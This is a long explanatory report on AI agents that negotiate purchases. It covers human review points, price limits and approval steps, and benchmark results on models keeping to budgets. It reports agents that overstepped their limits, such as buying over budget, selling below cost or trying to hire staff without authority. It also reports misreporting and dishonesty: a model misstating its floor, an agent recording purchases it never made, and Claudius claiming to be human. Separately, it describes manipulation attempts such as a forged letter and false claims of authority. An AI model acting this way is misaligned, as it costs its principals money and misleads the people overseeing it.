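People seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of that gap must come from plans being more debatable, but it still suggests that a purchasing manager should review a negotiation at one or two important points rather than after every message.

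A single check at the end of a deal may come too late. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. They finished about 14% faster with checks partway through than with a single check at the end, because they caught errors before the agent built on them. Thirty-nine of them preferred the earlier checks. In a negotiation, the natural places to check are before the first offer, when a wrong assumption is still easy to fix, and before the agent commits to the deal.

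Batching deals also saves time. If reviewing ten similar contract renewals in one sitting cuts the cost from $12 to $3 each, the $3,750 threshold falls to about $940. If the wait for a full batch triples the cost of delay, the threshold is $2,500. Batching therefore suits renewals that aren't due for weeks better than offers that expire tonight. The reviewer should still decide on each deal separately, because an "approve all" button makes it easy to miss a bad one.

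The firm can estimate *p* by having a person check a random sample of the deals that the agent closed alone. If 4 out of 200 are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The sample has to be random because deals that triggered a handoff are riskier than the rest and would make the estimate too high. The check comes too late to stop the sampled deals, but the firm can use the estimate to set the threshold for later ones.

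Past approvals are a poor basis for letting an agent buy without checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. This is a problem for Visa's idea, described earlier, that an agent might offer to stop checking after a thousand approvals. If the customer tapped "yes" without reading, those approvals are weak evidence that the purchases were good.

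Software can do some of the checking. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw. It was less effective on 52 risky actions from real use, missing 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

If a similar check for purchases caught 83% of mistakes and cost five cents with no delay, it would be worth running on any routine deal above about $10. Only about 0.35% of the deals it passed would still be wrong, too few to justify sending them to a person under the earlier assumptions, whatever the deal's price. The firm could save its reviewers for new suppliers, unusual clauses and the deals the check blocked. Nobody has shown that a check built for computer commands works this well on contracts, so the firm would have to test it on its own deals first.

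### When nobody answers

A manager may not answer a handoff because they are asleep, on a plane or ignoring the message. Zhao and Li's agent notifies the principal and pauses, but they give no rule for a principal who never replies. Zhao and Li's timeout applies when the conversation is inactive, such as when a counterparty stops writing for three days.

IMDA recommends denying the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Similarly, if Anthropic's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it shuts down. An agent should never treat silence as approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the underlying principle that an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

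A negotiating agent can deny an action and still continue the talks. Suppose a buyer offers $880 for the laptop if the deal includes the two-year replacement clause, the offer expires at noon, and the seller is on a flight. The agent can't accept the clause, but it has the authority to sell at $880 without it, so it can make that counteroffer. It can also ask the buyer for more time or contact a second person whom the seller has named. If all of that fails, it should let the offer lapse.

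Before it pauses, the agent should withdraw its open counteroffers or give them an expiry time, because another buyer could accept one while the seller is away.

A late answer can cause as much trouble as no answer. For example, a seller on a flight might land at three o'clock and approve an offer that expired at noon. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again whenever the details change after the review. The seller's approval, like the agent's own acceptance, should therefore apply to one exact version of an offer and expire when the offer does.

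Refusing by default when no human answers sometimes costs more than overspending. Suppose a broken pump has stopped a factory line, costing the firm $5,000 an hour, and the only available replacement costs $9,000 when the agent's limit is $8,000. Waiting ten hours for a manager to wake up would cost $50,000 to avoid overspending by $1,000. The firm can keep the decision with humans and still avoid the long wait by authorizing the agent in advance to pay up to $10,000 for that part if two named people fail to answer within half an hour.

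## How do limits and approval steps change the bargaining?

If the pump supplier knew about that $10,000 authority, it would have little reason to sell for $9,000 when it could ask for $10,000 and wait half an hour. If it instead believed that the agent could never pay more than $8,000, it might come down to $8,000 to avoid losing the sale. Limits protect a principal from the agent's mistakes, but they also affect the price when the counterparty knows or guesses them.

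### An agent that can't concede

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the maximum, so Schelling suggested making the claim true. The buyer could bet a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more, or could be an agent whose board has authorized $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for months. A seller who knows this has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

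Suppose the laptop's buyer, who would pay up to $900, limits the agent to $820. A seller who believes the limit takes $820, which is $20 better than no deal. The buyer gains $80, compared with $50 from splitting the difference at $850. But a seller who doesn't believe the limit holds out for $850 and loses the sale, because the agent can't pay that much. The tight limit is worthwhile only if the seller is more than 62.5% likely to believe it (50 ÷ 80).

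Sellers can use the same tactic. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, Cai and Cont (2004) modeled a seller who pays an intermediary a commission only above a minimum price, partly to gain an advantage over the buyer.

Schelling thought a limit is more convincing when it rests on a principle than when it is a bare number. "We pay the index price plus 3%" is easier to defend than "$820." Outside enforcement can also make a limit more convincing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to existing commitment devices, such as escrow payments and legal contracts, or building new ones.

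Like the seller's floor, the buyer's limit has to cover the whole deal. Otherwise the seller will push the buyer's agent to concede on terms the limit doesn't cover, such as shipping. Narrow authority can also help. If a supplier threatens to delay an existing order unless it gets a better price on a new one, an agent with no authority over the existing order can't make that trade.

### When both sides do it

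Schelling's buyer wins only if the seller hasn't already made a similar commitment at $19,000. Suppose the laptop's seller uses the same tactic and sets the selling agent's floor at $880. The buyer's agent can't go above $820, so there is no deal, even though both principals would gain from any price between $800 and $900.

| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
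|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $800 | $850 | $50 | $50 |
| $820 | $800 | $820 | $80 | $20 |
| $900 | $880 | $880 | $20 | $80 |
| $820 | $880 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

A tight limit is the better choice as long as fewer than 60% of counterparties use one. If exactly 60% of each side use tight limits, 36% of negotiations fail and everyone gains $32 on average, whatever limit they choose. If nobody used tight limits, everyone would gain $50.

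Schelling described a similar problem with offers sent by letter, where each side may sign a final offer before receiving the other's. Principals who use software agents are often in this position because they set their limits before the agents start negotiating.

A forced handoff can break the stalemate, since either principal can loosen a limit after hearing that the talks have failed. But the tactic works best when nobody can loosen the limits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives principals a reason to delegate more. It also warns of a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to commit first.

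Principals can also write a fallback into their agents' instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that "renegotiate" when their default positions would produce a bad result for both sides, moving to a result that is better for both. The agents negotiating over the laptop could keep their tight limits but agree to trade at $850 if the limits clash. Every principal would then choose a tight limit, every negotiation would end at $850, and each side would gain $50.

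The fallback price shouldn't depend on the limits. If it were the midpoint between them, the buyer could lower the price from $850 to $820 by setting a limit of $760. An outside price guide would be safer, provided each agent also checks the result against its principal's real reservation price.

### Asking for a new limit

Schelling saw that a counterparty may go to whoever can release the agent from a commitment. In his example, a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay above a certain price, and the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. With a purchasing agent, the seller can simply tell it to ask its boss for approval.

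In *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2001) considered a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its instructions. They found that the time this takes preserves part of the advantage of delegating. The advantage was smaller when it was easier to search for another trading partner.

In the laptop example, suppose the seller can insist that the agent ask the buyer to approve $850 instead of $820. If the buyer has a 40% chance of agreeing, and the $820 offer stands otherwise, insisting gains the seller $12 on average. If an answer takes two days and each day costs the seller $10, the wait costs $20, so the seller should take the $820. If the buyer can answer by phone within a minute, the seller should insist. Fast handoffs, though convenient, therefore make the agent's limit less useful in bargaining.

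### Deals that need approval

Unlike a limit, an approval step lets the principal refuse a price the agent has already agreed to. Most of the theory on approval steps concerns unions and governments, whose members or legislatures must ratify the deals their negotiators reach.

*Open- versus Closed-Door Negotiations* (Perry and Samuelson, 1994) compares closed-door talks, where the people a negotiator represents vote only on the final agreement, with open-door talks, where they can also end the talks after the other side rejects an offer. With open doors, the other side can learn something by rejecting an offer, presumably because people who let the talks continue show that they still want a deal, but it also risks ending the talks. In the model, the risk outweighs the benefit of learning, so the other side rejects fewer offers and the negotiator can demand more. By this logic, a principal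 who follows the chat and can visibly pull out has a stronger position than one who sees only the final contract.

Stricter approval can also get the buyer a lower price. Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, found that a group may get a larger share by requiring more than a simple majority, at the risk that a minority will block a good deal. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, also found that a group's share rises with its approval threshold. Suppose three managers would approve the laptop at up to $900, $870 and $840. A seller who needs two votes can ask for $870, but one who needs all three can ask for only $840. If the seller won't go below $860, the unanimity rule prevents a sale that two of the managers would have approved.

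A manager who needs the laptop may still refuse a price below $900, because a refusal often reopens the talks and could bring a better deal. Humphreys writes in *Strategic Ratification* that many earlier models treat a refusal as final, which implies that the manager's refusal wouldn't be credible. When Humphreys allowed for renewed talks, the approval requirement helped the negotiator in most cases, even though the approver preferred every possible deal to none. The effect disappeared when each party cared only about its own share of the money, so it is more relevant to contracts that also cover delivery or quality than to haggling over a single price.

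A seller who expects the buyer to reopen talks also bargains differently in the first round. Suppose a seller would settle for $850 but expects the buyer's manager to demand another $30 off. The seller can hold out for $880 with the agent, so that the manager's demand only brings the price back to $850. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. If the manager approves deals at that rate without asking for the discount, the buyer pays about $878 on average, so a careless approver can leave the buyer worse off than having no approver.

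An approval step is most likely to strengthen the principal when the counterparty would lose something from a refusal and knows that the approver does refuse deals. It is most likely to lead to a second round of demands when the approver can reopen any term without penalty. The counterparty can protect itself by offering its best price only if the deal is approved unchanged by a set time. This is a drawback of letting reviewers ask for a changed term, as suggested earlier. The principal can reduce it by telling the counterparty at the start which terms are subject to review.

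### Should the other side see the limit?

Schelling's tactic requires the other side to know the agent's instructions. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when both principals' contracts with their agents are common knowledge, any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, can become the only equilibrium. For the laptop, a sale at any price from $800 to $900 is efficient. Visible instructions can help the parties avoid a stalemate, but the result doesn't determine which side will get the better price. If the instructions are hidden, the buyer can announce a limit of $820 while privately authorizing $900, and the seller knows this is possible.

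Instructions that both sides can see have a large effect on how language models bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each agent's instructions stated how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, and both agents saw both figures. The parties' split of the gains varied, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. A firm can choose a figure that differs from its real cost of delay. When delay was moderately costly, seven of the nine models did better on average as sellers if their instructions stated a lower cost of delay than their principal really faced. The experiment didn't test the more common situation, in which the counterparty can't see the figure.

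Announcing a limit helps a buyer only if the limit is lower than the price the parties would otherwise have reached. If the laptop would otherwise sell for $850, announcing a limit of $820 may save the buyer $30, but announcing the buyer's true limit of $900 gives the seller a higher price to aim for.

Zhao and Li's GAIA comes close to the second case. The sample reply to the supplier who asks for $65,000 includes the sentence "Our approved range is $50K–$60K" and offers to escalate for approval. The supplier learns that the buyer can pay $60,000 and might be able to pay more.

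Disclosing the range saves time and may rescue a deal, but it can be expensive. Suppose the firm has an 80% chance of a deal at an average price of $55,000 if it keeps the range private, and a 90% chance at $60,000 if it discloses it. If the goods are worth $70,000 to the firm, it gains an average of $12,000 by keeping the range private and $9,000 by disclosing it. Disclosure is better only if the goods are worth more than $100,000. The agent could instead say that it can't accept $65,000 without approval, which reveals much less.

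The evidence from language models is mixed. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which tested older models, some sellers revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. The model buyers anchored on the seller's floor of $225,000, while human negotiators anchored near the midpoint of about $230,000 and settled there. (A later section describes buyers' agents that revealed their budgets.)

*Used Car Salesbots?* found nearly the opposite with five newer models. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the gains when only the seller knew both reservation prices, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them. The better-informed agent tended to concede toward the other side's ambitious opening offer. These agents were trading groceries worth a few dollars, so a supplier that learns a firm's $60,000 limit may not be as generous.

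Limits can also leak without anyone stating them. If an agent accepts $59,000 within seconds but takes two hours to answer an offer of $61,000, the supplier can guess where the threshold is. Waiting a similar time before every answer would hide the threshold but slow down deals.

### Bargaining around a known threshold

If suppliers learn that a firm's agent can approve orders of up to $5,000 alone, one that would have charged $4,300 may quote $4,950, because nobody will look at either price. Another that would have quoted $5,100 may come down to $4,990 to avoid the wait, which helps the firm. A $12,000 purchase can also become three orders of $4,000, each within the limit. The agent might split the order itself if the firm judges it by how many purchases it completes without help.

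Firms usually respond to order splitting with a cumulative cap. With a cap of $5,000 a month for each supplier, the second $4,000 order in a month would trigger a handoff. A supplier could still spread the orders over several months or bill through related companies, so the firm should also cap the total for each project.

A cumulative cap doesn't stop the supplier from quoting $4,950, but random review can. Suppose a reviewer who checks an order has a 70% chance of spotting the extra $650, and a supplier who is caught loses the $650 and future business worth $10,000. Checking about 9% of orders below the threshold is then enough to make the higher quote unprofitable, as long as suppliers know about the checks.

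The firm can also vary the limit with context. If the agent must ask about any price more than 5% above the last one paid, a rise from $4,300 to $4,950 triggers a review. But a supplier could then raise its price by 4% every month without triggering a review, which adds up to 60% in a year. The agent should therefore also compare the price with an outside benchmark. Limits that depend on context are harder to exploit, but they make planning more difficult for honest suppliers.

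### Can an agent honestly say "this is my limit"?

If the buyer would pay $900 for the laptop but has set the agent's limit at $820, the agent can truthfully say, "I'm not authorized to pay more than $820," but not that the laptop is worth no more than $820 to the buyer. "This is our final offer" is true only if the buyer has ruled out paying more.

Language models often blur these distinctions. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, another model rated the agents' honesty about their own reservation prices from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. When only one side knew both prices, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies were rarer, but one seller, Claude Opus 4.7, claimed a floor about $1 above its real one. Training a smaller model to maximize its gains made it less honest, so a firm that trains its agent to get better prices may also make it lie about its limits.

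A false limit can also backfire. As Schelling noted, a concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. If a firm tells a thousand suppliers it can't go higher, then pays more to those who push, all of them will learn to ask for more.

Offers to seek approval must also be true. *Empty Commitments* (2026) classifies promises that an agent has no way to keep. Some require a tool the agent lacks, such as a promise to email a summary without email access. Others depend on a person the agent can't direct, such as "A colleague will call you back." An agent should therefore say "I'll ask my manager" only if it can send the request, and it shouldn't promise an answer by noon unless the manager has agreed to give one.

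The agent doesn't have to volunteer that its client might approve a higher price. If the seller asks whether $820 is the most the buyer would pay, the agent can reply, "I can't agree to more than $820, and I don't discuss what my client might approve." This reply is honest, but an experienced seller will probably take it as a reason to ask for more.

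## Do language-model agents keep to their limits?

An agent that says "I can't agree to more than $820" is honest only if it would refuse $821. Kasbah's agents would always refuse, because their formula couldn't produce a number above the limit. A language model given its limit in a written instruction can still exceed it, and researchers have measured how often this happens in tens of thousands of test negotiations.

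An agent can also keep to its limit and bargain badly. Suppose the laptop's seller sets an $800 floor. Selling for $790 would break the limit, while selling for $801 to a buyer who would have paid $900 would respect it but cost the seller $99. The better recent models seldom break a plain price limit, but they lose their users a lot of money by accepting worse prices than they could have got.

### Budgets from generous to impossible

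Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, two from DeepSeek and two small ones from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, on 50 products, with at most 30 rounds per negotiation. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and it was instructed not to sell below that.

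Every pair negotiated over each product five times, with a different budget for the buyer each time. For a laptop with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be:

| Budget level | How the researchers set it | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail | $1,200 |
| Retail | The retail price | $1,000 |
| Middle | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $850 |
| Wholesale | The wholesale cost | $700 |
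| Low | 80% of wholesale | $560 |

At the lowest level, no price suits both sides, so the agents should walk away. Any deal at that level means at least one agent has ignored its instructions.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
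| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. They understate the risk to a buyer with little money, because no model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. At the other three budget levels, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in nearly 20% of negotiations and o3 in about 4.5%. Sellers also did worst against the poorest buyers. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations, and o4-mini sometimes did so too, though it never did at any other level.

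The counts depend on how the chats were read by GPT-4o, which was told to ignore add-ons such as warranties and insurance. A buyer with a $900 budget who agreed to $880 plus a $60 warranty would therefore have counted as within budget, so the true rate of overspending could be higher. GPT-4o could also have mistaken a vague reply for an acceptance, in which case the true rate could be lower.

### Expensive deals within the budget

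Generous budgets stopped the overspending but led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models to sometimes pay more than the retail price. In the chats Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began when the seller asked how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite an instruction not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller based its next offer on that figure. For example, a buyer's agent that reveals its $1,200 budget might accept an offer of $1,150 for the laptop, which is listed at $1,000, because the offer is within budget.

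Setting the ceiling at the lower of the budget and the listed price would prevent this, because the agent then couldn't pay $1,150 no matter what it had told the seller.

Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. They were told to get the lowest possible price but tended to accept the first one they could afford. The average discount fell as the budget rose, and differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Part of this gap is probably due to the budget limit itself, since a buyer with $850 can't pay $950. Still, the gap is another reason to base the ceiling on what the purchase is worth and to leave the account balance out of the agent's instructions.

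Some agents had the opposite problem and couldn't stop negotiating. Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation deadlocked if it reaches 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. Deadlocks were most common among weak models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one. This wastes computing time, and a real buyer might miss the chance to buy another laptop in the meantime.

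### Newer models and plain price limits

Most of these models are now well out of date. In tests published in 2026, newer models did better, and so did the same models when given better instructions.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. In a third of them, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price was acceptable to both. Agents made binding offers through a command separate from the chat. The instructions also required the agent to recall its limit and calculate what the deal would be worth before each decision.

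When a deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When no deal was possible, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4%, while the rate for sellers ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. In Zhu and colleagues' study, o3 had overspent in 2.7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1 in 2.2%. The products and budgets were different, and some of the earlier breaches may have been misread chats, but the improvement suggests that the required calculation and the separate command help.

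*TERMS-Bench* put 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, against a program whose behavior the researchers controlled. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no critical violations. The worst model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had them in 2.06% of negotiations. That figure counts invalid moves as well as broken price limits, and few of the violations ended in a bad purchase. In the 600 negotiations where no deal was possible, Qwen3.6-Plus closed one and the other models closed none.

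Zero breaches in 1,800 negotiations is a good record, but it doesn't rule them out. As a rule of thumb, an event that doesn't occur in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.17%, so a firm with 100,000 negotiations a year could see up to about 170 breaches. The controlled program could bargain hard, but it didn't forge instructions or pretend to be the agent's boss, and a real counterparty might do either.

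Small models remain risky, and so does turning off a model's ability to reason at length before it answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, had each model sell a product to one of three buyers, with too few messages to bargain at length with all of them. They counted how often the seller proposed or accepted a price below its cost:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
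|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.3% | 3.9% |

Each figure comes from 256 negotiations, so the difference for GPT-5.1 is a single case. The difference for Qwen3-30B is much larger. A firm that turns reasoning off to save a fraction of a cent per message could have an agent that goes below cost in more than a third of its negotiations.

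A model may also break a limit that nobody thought to write down. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a small open model set prices for a freight broker without being told to stand by its earlier offers. A human broker would know without being told that going back on an offer annoys carriers. The model did it 2.64 times per negotiation on average, while a coded pricing rule never did.

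### Obeying the floor and losing the money

In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning never went below cost, but its deals captured only 18% of the gap between cost and list price. For a laptop with a cost of $800 and a list price of $1,000, that would mean selling at $836. The model wrote to nearly all the buyers but sold to the one with the largest budget only 38% of the time, barely better than choosing at random.

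One sale by a smaller model was even worse. The product cost $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The agent wrote to only one buyer and sold for $19.00, which was 25 cents above cost and would have passed any check on the floor. Another buyer had a budget of $40.11.

Liu and colleagues then trained that model for the task. Its reward was the share of the gap it captured, or zero if there was no deal, with a penalty of 1 for going below cost. Within the first 12 of 72 training steps, breaches fell from about 25% of negotiations to 0.5%, but the model was still selling close to cost. It began to find the best buyer and hold out for more only after about 30 steps. By the end it had no breaches in the test and captured 70% of the gap, equivalent to selling the laptop for $940. It isn't surprising that the model learned the floor first, because respecting a floor takes one comparison, whereas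 getting a good price means working out what a stranger would pay.

*TERMS-Bench* also found that keeping to limits and bargaining well don't always go together. GPT-4o-mini had no critical violations but closed only 52% of the possible deals and captured 19% of the available gains. A simple program that gave up a fixed percentage of its remaining room each round captured 27% to 39%, depending on the percentage. GLM-5.1 captured 69%, among the best results, but had violations in 1.3% of negotiations.

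All 13 models captured less value when the counterparty's messages gave real clues about its attitude. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, so a counterparty can get a better price just by being friendly, without challenging the limit.

Bad bargaining can cost more than broken limits. Suppose one agent sells laptops $50 below the floor 2% of the time, which costs the seller an average of $1 per sale. Another never goes below the floor but sells for $836 when it could have got $940, which costs the seller $104 every time. The first problem may still worry the seller more, because the agent's instructions don't guarantee that a breach won't exceed $50.

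### When checking the limit takes arithmetic

GPT-4o-mini rarely went over budget in Zhu and colleagues' study and had no violations in *TERMS-Bench*. But 36% of its negotiations in the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ended in a contract that lost money for one side.

In that experiment, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer sells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the manufacturer knows only that each is equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and the deal loses value with each round. The researchers tested a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. They left out approval steps and other safeguards to see what the models would do alone.

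Both agents had instructions to reject any contract with an expected loss. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models still ended in such a contract. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that could reason before answering, had a rate of 2.9%. When flagships from different companies negotiated, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

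GPT-4o-mini probably did poorly because its limit was no longer a number it could look up. Suppose demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the retailer orders 40 units for $2,300. If it sold all of them, it would take in $2,400 and make $100. But some units go unsold when demand is below 40, and the retailer can't make up for this when demand is higher because it has only 40 to sell. If demand follows a bell curve, expected sales are about 36 units and expected revenue is about $2,160, so the retailer's expected loss is about $140. Of the 138 errors the researchers classified, 109 were retailers agreeing to pay more than their expected revenue, and the rest were manufacturers accepting less than their costs.

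The study recommends an automatic profit check for both sides when a firm uses weaker models, and lighter monitoring for stronger ones. But the check is only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to leave it out for any model.

The researchers also compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a theoretical prediction in which each side plays its best strategy against the other's and uses the offers it sees to update its beliefs about what the other side knows. In the equilibrium, the parties agree after an average of 1.25 rounds, while the agents took 2.98. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. After the experiment's charge for delay, that share fell to 66%, compared with 96% in the equilibrium. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, so the 66% is best read as a warning about deals where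 each round waits for a person.

The agents also split the profit more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer received 40% of the profit, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer received 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. A principal who is hurt less by delay may therefore gain less from that advantage than the equilibrium predicts.

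The profit split also depended on the vendor. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. As a seller against the other companies' flagships, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit. A price floor or ceiling would not reveal this weakness, so the study suggests simulating the exact pairing of models before letting an agent negotiate real deals.

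### Claude's shop and its AI manager

The counterparties in these experiments were mostly other programs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent whose customers enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that builds and tests AI-run businesses, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran the shop.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It handed out discounts and free items, and it quoted low prices without checking its costs. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

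For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 and gave it better tools. It could always see what it had paid for each item, look up prices and delivery times in a web browser, and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that acted as CEO. Its rules included "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop gave away money it had saved on discounts. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic wrote that the business may have started making money in spite of the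 CEO.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. A story that persuades Claudius, the shopkeeper, is therefore likely to persuade Cash, the manager, too. In the handoff formula, such a reviewer has a low *q* for the mistakes the agent tends to make. Cash also wasn't always supervising, since on some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence."

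Required procedures helped more. Before quoting a price for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and the delivery time. Its prices went up and its promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks with losses largely disappeared as the second phase went on. It's hard to say how much the procedures contributed, because Anthropic was changing the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees were getting tired of asking for discounts.

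Some of the remaining failures had nothing to do with price. An employee proposed locking in a price of $260 for 400 pounds of onions in January, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price later. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The sum was small and the price was reasonable, so only a limit on the type of contract would have stopped the deal. Claudius also tried to hire a colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

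Claudius made another mistake that could have disabled the approval rule. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee falsely claimed to have the support of a whole department. Claudius believed the claim and announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the actual CEO. A rule that an agent must ask its boss provides little protection if the agent can be wrong about who its boss is.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arise because the model was trained to be helpful and so acts like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the shop, and they also found ways to get things for free.

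### A boutique, a café and a conference

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Its San Francisco boutique, Andon Market, opened with $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). An agent called Luna runs the store, and its duties include hiring and dealing with vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna also chooses the products and sets the prices. It ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

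Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona, the agent that ordered supplies for its café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame."

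An agent could buy all of this at good prices and within its spending limit. Someone needed to ask whether the café could use the eggs, so handing off to a person the first time the agent orders a new kind of product would have been more useful than a lower limit. The café does use napkins, so the system could instead flag any napkin order larger than a few months' supply.

These mistakes also caused trouble for suppliers, because Mona often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. His rule would require far more handoffs than the formula in the earlier section, because that formula includes only the principal's losses. A firm that wants to keep its suppliers should include some of their losses too.

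In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes another test, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and also tried to trick it. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and declared a request official. Vendo refused, showing more resistance than Claudius had in the vote for CEO.

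Vendo did worse at keeping records. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. An agent with bad records also can't tell how much of a cumulative cap it has left to spend, so the running total should come from the payment system.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doesn't think humans could do much better than the vending machine in Anthropic's office. The article describes the machine as running with no human input, but Anthropic says people were still checking its purchases, so its success is weak evidence that an agent can safely spend money alone. Andon Labs takes at least one precaution at its boutique, where the company itself employs the two workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay.

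### Worse deals that nobody noticed

In Project Deal, agents for 69 Anthropic employees closed 186 deals without anyone approving them. The participants didn't know that Anthropic was running four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

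On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

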